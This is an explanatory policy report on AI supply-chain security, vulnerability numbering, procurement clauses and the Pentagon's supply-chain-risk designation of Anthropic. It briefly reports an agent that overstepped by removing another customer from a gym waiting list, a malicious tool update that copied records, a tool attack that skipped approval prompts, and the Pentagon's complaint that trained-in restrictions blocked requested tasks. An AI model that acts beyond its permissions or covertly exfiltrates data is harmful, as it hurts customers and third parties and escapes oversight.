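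Malicious software that works as its author intended is not a vulnerability, because the program has no mistake to fix. Authorities must not assign CVE numbers to general-purpose malicious code. postmark-mcp is a borderline case because its early versions were harmless, so an authority might have called it a product modified to become malicious. However, Snyk lists no CVE number for it. A tool without a CVE number can't affect an agency's deadline through the KEV catalogue, because the directive identifies listed flaws by that number.

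### Forcing behaviour into a software category

In the gym-booking incident, the user made an ordinary request and nobody injected any text. Someone who needs a number for a report might still misclassify it as CWE-1427, because that is the best-known type for language models. A developer who acted on that label would try to clean the agent's input, which would not have stopped the agent from removing another customer from the waiting list. GCVE reproduces MITRE's warning that even jailbreaking may need a different type.

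A better test is whether a product failed to enforce a limit it was supposed to enforce. Amazon's tool was supposed to ask before running code, but an attacker could make it run code without asking, so Amazon had a flaw to fix. The gym's booking system may also have had a flaw, since it accepted reservations too early. If the user's agent was not required to ask before each change, its behaviour was harmful, but the software did not fail to enforce a limit.

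The programme's rules leave some room for argument. Authorities should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, especially if their behaviour is surprising or poorly documented, so an agent delivered with approvals switched off might qualify. An authority that still can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign a number. Views on what counts as a vulnerability can also change, as they did for sending passwords unencrypted. For now, the gym incident belongs in an incident report and in the user's list of missing controls.

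### The strain on the system in 2026

The number of records roughly doubled in 2026, which slows all of these steps. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the tracker CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 records by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November. Both counts exceeded the full-year forecast of 96,000 cited in O'Flaherty's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the volume to AI-assisted searches for flaws.

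Several speakers at the July forum warned against panic. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security said that CVE exists to name vulnerabilities and that a longer list does not mean more danger. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence said that published vulnerabilities were growing much faster than those attackers actually use. But VulnCheck estimates that a steady 1.4% or so are exploited, which would mean about 670 in 2025 and 1,400 by mid-November 2026. If that is right, most records still need no urgent action, but the number that need it has also doubled.

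NIST's National Vulnerability Database can no longer keep up. NIST used to add details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to every record. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that it processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, without clearing its backlog. Since 15 April it has given priority to three groups, which The Hacker News' *NIST Limits CVE Enrichment* (2026) lists:

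- vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue
- vulnerabilities in software that the federal government uses
- vulnerabilities in critical software, such as programs that run with high privileges.

NIST still lists the rest but doesn't schedule them for further work, and it now treats its unprocessed records from before March 2026 the same way. Anyone may email NIST to ask it to process a particular record. A small company's agent tool could easily fall outside all three groups, in which case a customer's scanner may fail to match a flaw to the tool.

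NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one. That authority is often the supplier. Amazon, for example, provided both scores for CVE-2026-78379. Buyers have therefore lost an independent check on many suppliers' ratings, and a single answer in the scoring can determine whether a vulnerability is rated "high" or "critical".

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the forum. Some described a tenfold increase in vulnerability reports, along with duplicates and well-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Daniel Larson of CISA said that overloaded suppliers may struggle to validate reports in time, which makes the 72-hour limit for public flaws harder to meet. The survey covered people who chose to attend, and its organisers called it a beta test, so the replies are better evidence of what problems exist than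 of how common they are.

Participants did not agree on how far the programme should change. Two smaller efforts are under way. In September, CISA published a framework for the "Quality Era" of CVE, which aims to improve the data as volumes rise, as Mascellino reports in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (2026). The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial for AI companies that find flaws in other people's products. These companies must have people validate their findings. If the supplier is not a numbering authority, the AI company may publish a record 72 hours after contacting it, provided nobody else has published one. A small toolmaker could therefore have three days between first hearing of a flaw and its publication, although the AI company must also follow a disclosure process meant to limit that danger.

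Chris Nims of Capital One questioned whether companies should spend so much time deciding which flaws to fix first. He told the forum that engineers can take longer to debate whether a flaw is exploitable than to fix it, and that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no changes from reviewers. The invoicing firm could fix its own agent's code this way, but it would still have to wait for the toolmaker to repair the tool or stop using it.

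## Turning guidance into purchase requirements

Government guidance gives the invoicing firm no claim against the toolmaker, so the firm can only wait. A contract could have given it a claim, and the firm's own customers can ask it for similar promises. Some American contracts already contain an AI clause. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act will impose security requirements on many products from December 2027, whether or not customers ask for them.

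### From advice to a condition of sale

In the joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend logging agents' tool use in a form people can read. The table shows how that recommendation becomes a binding requirement for a supplier.

| Step | What happens to the advice | Who decides | Evidence from the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Agencies recommend logging tool use | The supplier decides whether to follow it | None |
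| Technical standard | A standards body turns it into a requirement that someone can check | The body's members | None until a customer or law asks for it |
| Control set | An organisation picks logging controls from a catalogue and fills in the details | The organisation that runs the system | A plan showing how the system meets each control |
| Contract clause | The supplier promises to record every tool call and keep the records for a year | Buyer and supplier | Whatever the clause names, such as sample logs |
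| Assessment | An assessor makes test calls and looks for them in the logs | The assessor reports, and the buyer accepts or refuses | A working system, its logs and staff who can answer questions |

A buyer can copy advice straight into a contract, but should choose the sentences carefully. "The supplier shall follow the joint guidance" would be a poor clause because the guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices, many with no obvious test, and the parties would argue about what the supplier had promised.

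### NIST's unfinished controls for agents

US federal agencies choose their security controls from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53. An overlay adapts that catalogue to one kind of system by selecting the relevant controls and explaining how to apply them. NIST is writing overlays for AI under a project called COSIS, which was called COSAiS until 20 October 2026. The name changed after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

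NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* project plans five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. So far it has published only a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline, in January 2026, which concerns predictive AI. NIST had hoped to publish a first draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. No overlay for agents exists yet, so buyers cannot require compliance with one and suppliers cannot truthfully advertise it.

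The finished overlays will be voluntary for companies, which can adopt only the suggestions they want. Until the overlays are finished, a buyer can select controls directly from SP 800-53. For example, AU-2 covers which events to log, and CM-8 covers the inventory of components.

### Cloud services and FedRAMP

The US government already has a program, FedRAMP, for assessing cloud services against requirements based largely on the controls in SP 800-53. In the traditional procedure, the provider documents its controls, an independent assessor tests them, and each agency reviews the results and decides whether to use the service. A newer procedure, 20x, relies more on evidence that software collects automatically.

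If a cloud provider will handle an agency's data, the agency generally needs a FedRAMP-certified service. If the invoicing firm hosts its agent, meeting this requirement may cost the firm more than meeting any AI clause. If the agency installs the agent on its own servers, FedRAMP doesn't apply to the agent, and the agency has to do its own assessment. In either case, the agency should ask which outside tools the assessment covered, because certifying the agent's hosting doesn't protect records that the agent sends to an unassessed tool.

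### The White House drops its general rule

For software in general, the White House has moved in the opposite direction. It rescinded a requirement that agencies obtain a producer's signed statement about its development practices before using certain software, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* recounts that the White House introduced a common form for these statements after the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders reached government networks through a supplier's software update.

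Vought (2026), the budget office's director, withdrew that rule on 23 January in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. Agencies may still use the form, and they may write contracts that entitle them to a current SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, Vought advises them to ask for an SBOM that covers the software running in production. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their own software and hardware. The firm's federal customer must therefore record that it uses the invoicing agent, but can decide whether to ask what the agent contains.

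Vought refers agencies to the 2025 draft of the SBOM elements, but a contract written now should name the final July 2026 text.

### Defence purchases

The latest defence authorisation act in force covers fiscal year 2026 and was enacted in December 2025. As of mid-October 2026, the House had passed its bill for fiscal year 2027, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

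Two sections of the 2026 act concern AI security. Section 1512 requires a policy for securing AI used within the Pentagon against risks such as poisoned training data and jailbreaks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The policy was due within 180 days, by 16 June. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports that a review due on 31 August had to identify gaps and consider commercial products that protect AI while it runs.

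Section 1513 matters more to suppliers because it requires the Pentagon to write a security framework and apply it, through the defence purchasing regulations, to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that the Pentagon must weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, and that Congress set no deadline for the requirements, only for a progress update, due by 16 June. The title compares the framework to the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors, which started with a provision in the 2020 act and took years to finalise.

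A defence supplier therefore shouldn't assume that section 1513 already binds it, because its duties come from the clauses in its contract. The invoicing firm's American customer is a civilian agency, so neither section applies to that sale.

### A federal contract clause on AI

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, has gone further by adding an AI clause, numbered 552.239-7001, for contracts in which the government buys a language model or a product that materially depends on one. The clause expressly covers agents. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a change to its own purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers could use the clause immediately, had to use it from 19 October, and may add it to existing contracts.

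The clause covers only some federal purchases. GSA planned to add it on 6 November to its schedule contracts, the pre-negotiated agreements that other agencies order from, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause may apply if the customer ordered through one of these contracts, but GSA's rules do not govern a contract the customer wrote itself.

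Where the clause applies, the supplier must:

- tell the contracting officer within 72 hours about a material violation of the clause
- give notice within seven calendar days of a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the output less accurate
- use "best efforts" to vet subcontractors, and keep evidence that it did so
- accept that the government may test the model and suspend its use at any time.

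The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, so a supplier cannot take these rights back in the small print.

None of this fits the altered invoicing tool very well. The seven-day notice concerns changes in how the model behaves, but an update that secretly copies records might not change the model's answers or safeguards. The clause may also not cover the toolmaker. The firm must extend it only to subcontractors that both handle government data and design, develop, deploy or operate AI under the contract. A toolmaker that only supplies ordinary invoice-checking code, which the firm runs on its own servers, probably meets neither condition, so the customer needs a separate term about tools.

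### From a UK code to a European standard

The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The code is voluntary. It sets out 13 principles for securing an AI system from design to disposal, and identifies which apply to developers and which to the organisations that operate the system.

The government took the code to ETSI, which turned it into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a full European standard, EN 304 223. National standards bodies across Europe approved the standard, so a buyer in Germany or Spain has more reason to cite it than a British government code. One of its principles also calls for developers to document their prompts, which the SBOM lists leave out, as well as their data and models.

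The standard is still voluntary, so a buyer who wants to rely on it has to name the version in the contract and say who will check compliance. A supplier could claim that a product is "aligned with EN 304 223" after doing no more than reading the standard. A more useful term would require a table that lists each requirement, how the product meets it and where the proof is. The supplier could mark requirements that do not apply and explain why.

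### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements, including software, that companies sell in the EU, whether or not a contract calls for compliance. It entered into force in December 2024, and its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. Under the Act as adopted, the product requirements apply from 11 December 2027. A product already on the market by then has to meet them only if the manufacturer substantially modifies it afterwards.

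From that date a manufacturer must assess the product's security risks and sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The product must have secure default settings, protect data, limit its exposure to attack and be able to record relevant activity. The manufacturer must also take due care over components from other companies, fix vulnerabilities promptly and provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years.

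Most manufacturers may assess their own products. They prepare technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. Products that the Act lists as important or critical face stricter procedures, which can include an outside assessment. Authorities can fine a company that breaches the main requirements up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

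The invoicing firm first has to work out whether it sells a product. If customers install the agent, the Act covers it, along with any remote processing by the firm that the agent needs to function. If customers only use the agent through a website, it is probably a service outside the Act. Customers of the hosted version would then get less from the Act than customers of the installed version, even though both use the same agent and tool.

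### Sample terms for the invoicing agent

The terms below are a starting point for a customer of the invoicing firm. No official document sets the ten-day or twelve-month period, so the parties can choose others.

1. **Component list.** With each release, the supplier gives the customer a machine-readable SBOM that includes every tool the agent can call. For a hosted agent, the list describes the software running in production.
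2. **Tool changes.** The supplier gives ten working days' notice before it changes a tool's version, description or access, and keeps the approved version until the customer agrees. It may install an urgent security fix after testing it, with notice on the same day.
3. **Logging.** The supplier records each tool call with its inputs and result, and keeps the record for twelve months where the agent cannot alter it.
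4. **Audit.** Once a year, and after any incident, the customer or an independent assessor may inspect the logs, the component list and the supplier's checks on its toolmakers.

The next table shows which documents support each term and whether anything requires it in December 2026.

| Term | Support | Mandatory today for the US agency's purchase? | Mandatory today for an EU customer's purchase? |
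|---|---|---|---|
| Component list | Joint guidance; Vought's memo | No, the agency may ask for one | No; the Act requires an SBOM from December 2027 |
| Tool changes | Joint guidance, which recommends an approved list of tools and versions | Only in part, where GSA's clause applies | Only when the firm adds or replaces a company that handles personal data for it |
| Logging | Joint guidance; SP 800-53 | In general terms, for a FedRAMP-certified service | No specific duty to log tool calls; the Act's recording requirement starts in December 2027 |
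| Audit | Joint guidance, which recommends outside reviews; GSA's clause | Only in part, where GSA's clause applies | Yes, if the firm processes personal data on the customer's behalf |

The "yes" in the last row comes from the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which requires a company to have a contract with anyone who processes personal data for it. The contract must allow audits, but only of how personal data is handled, so a customer that also wants to inspect the firm's tests of new tool versions should ask for that in the contract.

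Buyers will still need a contract term to get the component list after December 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act will then require manufacturers to draw up this list, called a software bill of materials (SBOM), and show it to the authorities on request, but manufacturers may decide whether to share it with customers.

The firm can't keep the second promise unless the toolmaker makes the firm a similar one. If the tool came from a public library on standard terms, nobody may be willing to give notice, but the firm could still copy one approved version and refuse automatic updates. If the toolmaker hosts the tool, the firm needs a signed commitment from the toolmaker or a different toolmaker.

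Ten days' notice of version 1.4.1 would have given the firm time to test the new version and compare its hash, and other users might have found the hidden code first. The notice itself would not have revealed that someone had altered the version, and would probably have described an ordinary update.

### Better security or more paperwork?

Purchase rules could raise security well beyond the contracts they appear in. A firm that builds proper logging into a product for a federal customer has little reason to sell everyone else a worse version. Unlike guidance, the rules also carry penalties. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* describes a steady run of settlements in 2025 between the US Justice Department and companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms without doing the work to comply. Companies that prepared early gained an advantage in the defence market.

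Those settlements also support critics of the requirements, because they show that companies signed the terms and carried on as before. Vought called the withdrawn software form "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. A security practitioner quoted in *SBOM Regs Rolled Back* agreed that the old rules had become "compliance-by-paperwork" and preferred penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. Sonatype's *OMB Rolled Back the Rules. Security Did Not Get Easier* counters that removing paperwork does not improve security either, and that proof provided on request arrives after customers have installed the software. Sonatype has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells tools that produce continuous evidence.

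Vought's memo contains no figures on what the form achieved or cost. It may be fair to call the form "unproven", but the memo doesn't prove that it failed. The objection is strongest against rules that require only a signature. The toolmaker could have signed the form honestly in January and still shipped an altered update months later. A hash comparison would have detected the change with very little paperwork.

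The worry that security requirements favour large suppliers is harder to dismiss. Much of the cost of an assessment is the same whether a company has ten customers or ten thousand, so it takes a larger share of a small company's income. GSA's OneGov programme, which negotiates government-wide deals directly with suppliers, signed its first direct contract with a small business only in October 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). That fits the worry, but it is weak evidence about security rules, because a programme built around bulk discounts would start with large suppliers anyway.

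Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia all criticised the June draft of the AI clause rather than welcoming it as a barrier against smaller rivals. They objected partly because it might have excluded open-source AI, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. GSA then narrowed the clause, which now reaches only subcontractors that handle government data. It also caps what a supplier pays towards decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the order. Both changes should help small companies. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still saw "several areas that could hamper technology companies" in selling to the government, according to Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’*.

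On balance, purchase requirements are worthwhile when the buyer will check the evidence, so a buyer with few staff should ask for less of it. A customer that will never open an SBOM gains little by demanding one. It would do better to require its approval for tool changes, and to accept a small supplier's logs and test results instead of making it pay for a certificate.

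## Excluding a supplier as a supply-chain risk and contesting the label

US officials may exclude a supplier that they consider a supply-chain risk, even if it meets every requirement in its contract. The exclusion can also stop other contractors from using the supplier's products in their work for the same agency. Two statutes grant this power, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, and the Pentagon used both against Anthropic in March 2026. A court in California has since struck down the § 3252 designation, while an appeals court in Washington has upheld the § 4713 designation.

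### The two statutes side by side

Congress enacted § 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. In 2018 it gave the power to agency heads generally by enacting § 4713 as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The table follows the descriptions in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

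| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of War | The head of the agency |
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" the system | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" the product |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, and the types of purchasing action that the agency may take |
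| Notice | To committees of Congress, with a discussion of the less intrusive measures considered | To the supplier, with a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Reach | Information technology for national security systems | The agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |
| Court | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

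The Pentagon's own rules add a step to § 3252. The under secretary for intelligence must assess the risk before the Secretary decides.

Neither statute lets an official forbid a contractor to do any business at all with the excluded supplier.

The altered invoicing tool shows how § 4713 might work in an ordinary case. Suppose an employee of the toolmaker added the code that copied customer records. The firm's American customer is a civilian agency, so § 3252 does not apply. But its head could argue under § 4713 that someone had maliciously added an unwanted function and extracted data. The head would also have to find that lesser measures, such as blocking version 1.4.1 and going back to 1.4.0, were not enough. If the agency then excluded the toolmaker, the firm would have to replace the tool in its agency work but could keep it for customers in the EU.

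### A dispute over two uses of Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those terms were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

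That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing law did not account for how much AI could change surveillance.

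The Pentagon held that the law and the military chain of command should decide how soldiers use a tool, and that no vendor should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later declared that Anthropic's leaders had discussed exceptions at a December meeting. By his account, the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to get one. A commander could reasonably object to this arrangement. The Pentagon also had few alternatives at the time. Michael said in May that it had relied on a single AI vendor for its classified systems, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

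On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

### The announcement and the notices

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company as a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

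The formal documents came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determinations on 3 March. On 4 March, Anthropic received separate notices under the two statutes. It did not receive the § 4713 determination itself until 19 March, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts. The California court dates this order 5 March, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives 6 March, so the deadline fell on 1 or 2 September.

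Michael's memo gave three main reasons for the designation:

- Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.
- The model is a "black box", so a new version could contain changes that the Pentagon would not notice.
- The company had become hostile in the press, and one of its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

Anthropic answered each of these points in court. It gave evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before anyone may use it. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. Anthropic did not claim a right to the Pentagon's business and had offered to help it move to another supplier.

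### Opposite results in March and April

Anthropic filed challenges in both courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation until she could decide the case. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by other lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

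The D.C. Circuit considered only the § 4713 exclusion, which it refused to suspend on 8 April. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces much of the order. The three judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm, mainly financial, but gave more weight to the harm of making the military keep an unwanted AI supplier during an active conflict. They expressly did not decide whether the designation was lawful, and set an early hearing because Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges".

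The two courts dealt with different statutes, although some headlines presented the April order as a reversal of the March injunction. After the April order, the Pentagon could exclude Claude under § 4713 but could not enforce the § 3252 designation.

### The August judgment on § 3252

In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252, which she read as aimed at hidden acts by an adversary, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. By then the government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. It argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version and that the Pentagon no longer trusted the company. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model.

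The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found procedural failures. Hegseth had stated that no less intrusive measures were available, but the record contained no discussion of such measures. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided the risk assessment, although the rules required one from the under secretary for intelligence.

Lin also held that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its public statements about military AI, which the First Amendment protects, and by denying the company notice and a hearing beforehand. She doubted that the stated fear was genuine. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, news outlets reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

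Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for five agencies on one of the claims because they had taken only interim steps, and for a few others that had taken no part. For the rest, she cancelled the designation and granted a permanent injunction, which she refused to delay for even seven days. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

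A week later, on 3 September, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the Pentagon and for the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The post was correct about the § 4713 designation, which Lin's judgment did not affect, but wrong about the § 3252 designation. A contractor who read only the post could not tell which one Michael meant.

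### The September ruling on § 4713

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for finding a risk covered by the statute. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. The disagreement over the military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

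The outcome depended heavily on how the majority read two verbs in the definition. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written for a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither meaning requires a bad motive, so the majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

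The D.C. Circuit also rejected both constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. On free speech, it held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding from the statute's wording and history that Congress meant it to cover deliberate, deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

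The two courts' readings of the statutes can both be right, because "an adversary" is narrower than "any person" and "subvert" suggests hostility more strongly than "manipulate" does. Their findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin was also judging broader measures, including the two angry posts, but both courts had to decide what motivated the Pentagon's actions in the same week. Lin saw those actions as punishment for public criticism, while the majority in Washington attributed them to a failed contract negotiation.

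On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive.

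### Which orders a contractor had to follow

Officials announced more than the law allowed, so contractors had to work out which statements bound them.

| Measure | What it covered | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All use by federal agencies | Injunction against the agencies that carried it out, 27 August |
| Hegseth's order | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | Unlawful, 27 August; the government conceded that no statute supported it |
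| § 3252 designation | National security systems | Unlawful, 27 August |
| § 4713 designation | Anthropic's work for the Pentagon, directly or through contractors | Lawful, 25 September; rehearing requested |

Under the § 4713 designation, a defence contractor may not use Claude in its work for the Pentagon but may use it for other customers, including civilian agencies. The D.C. Circuit noted in April that the Pentagon had not prohibited such use, and MeriTalk described the position the same way.

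Many companies reacted to the broader announcements anyway. According to Lin's judgment, one partner replaced Claude in a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts. Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026, if every measure took effect. However, Amodei had said publicly that the formal designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers, and the D.C. Circuit cited this in April when it weighed the harm.

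After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The statute does not require contractors to stop entirely, but doing so may be cheaper for a company that works almost only for the Pentagon, because it would not have to keep two sets of tools apart. A company with one small defence contract would probably do better to keep that work separate.

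A contractor that hears of a designation can go through these steps:

1. **Get the formal document.** Ask the contracting officer for the notice or contract clause, and find out which statute and which agency it names. A social media post is not enough.
2. **List the affected contracts.** Include subcontracts, since the company may be working for the agency through another contractor.
3. **Find the product.** Check whether it is part of what the company delivers, whether staff use it to do the work, and whether it is built into another supplier's software.
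4. **Check the reach.** Under § 3252, ask whether the work involves a national security system. Under § 4713, ask whether it is work for the agency that made the designation.
5. **Ask about unclear cases in writing.** Keep the answer, and note any deadline for removing the product.
6. **Check again after each ruling.** Record the date and the statute, because a judgment on one designation may leave another in force.

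If the invoicing agent runs on Claude, the firm can still sell it to its civilian agency customer, which the Pentagon's exclusion does not cover. It can also sell the agent to a defence manufacturer that uses it only for commercial invoices. If the manufacturer used it to process invoices as part of a Pentagon contract, the exclusion would probably apply.

Step 5 matters most for work that Claude has already influenced. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products containing "Anthropic-assisted work product". A programmer may have used Claude to write a few hundred lines of code that are now part of a much larger program. Removing Claude from the programmer's computer is simple, but finding and rewriting those lines may be very expensive. Rewriting them might also not improve security if people have reviewed the code.

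### How a supplier can contest a designation

A supplier designated under both statutes has to bring two cases. Anthropic got its first relief in California 23 days after the determinations, but waited 206 days for a decision in Washington, which went against it. A supplier that misses the 60-day limit under § 4713 may have no other court to go to, because the statute bars review elsewhere.

The supplier should immediately ask for the determination and the evidence behind it. Lin found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works, and that the company could easily have corrected the misunderstanding if it had seen the reasoning in time. A supplier can also propose less intrusive measures in writing, such as independent tests of each update or restrictions limited to certain systems. An official who ignores these proposals risks a court finding that less intrusive measures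 were not considered.

The Pentagon put the Chinese company Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for some government contracts and funding. According to Lin's judgment, the D.C. Circuit held on 18 August 2026 that, because the government had shown no particular need for urgency, it should have given Hesai notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply in writing before listing it. But the court sent the decision back to the Pentagon without cancelling it, so Hesai stayed on the list.

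Five weeks later, the same court accepted that the Pentagon could notify Anthropic first and hear from it afterwards. Section 4713 expressly allows this in urgent cases, which helps explain the different result. It is still odd that an American contractor with a Top Secret clearance had no right to be heard beforehand when a company on a list of Chinese military firms did. Anthropic also argues in its petition that the Secretary skipped the steps Congress required.

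### How governments exclude foreign suppliers

Most well-known exclusions concern companies that a foreign government might control. Officials have usually named a country, a legal power or an ownership link as the source of the risk.

| Exclusion | Who decided | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, Russian antivirus software | The Department of Homeland Security in 2017, then Congress, then the Commerce Department in 2024 | First civilian agencies, then the whole federal government, then new sales to anyone in the US |
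| Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese equipment makers | Congress, in section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act | Federal purchases, and contractors that use the equipment in their own business |
| DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer | Congress, in the 2026 defence authorisation act | Pentagon systems, and contractors' work for the Pentagon |
| High-risk suppliers in the EU | The European Commission and member states, under a proposal from January 2026 | Important technology in critical sectors, starting with mobile networks |

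The United States banned Kaspersky software from federal networks in stages. Officials worried that Russian law could force the company to help Russian intelligence, and antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer. The Department of Homeland Security gave agencies 90 days to begin removing the software and invited the company to respond. Congress then passed a wider ban. Kaspersky sued and lost in the D.C. Circuit in 2018. The court accepted that Congress was protecting federal networks, not punishing the company.

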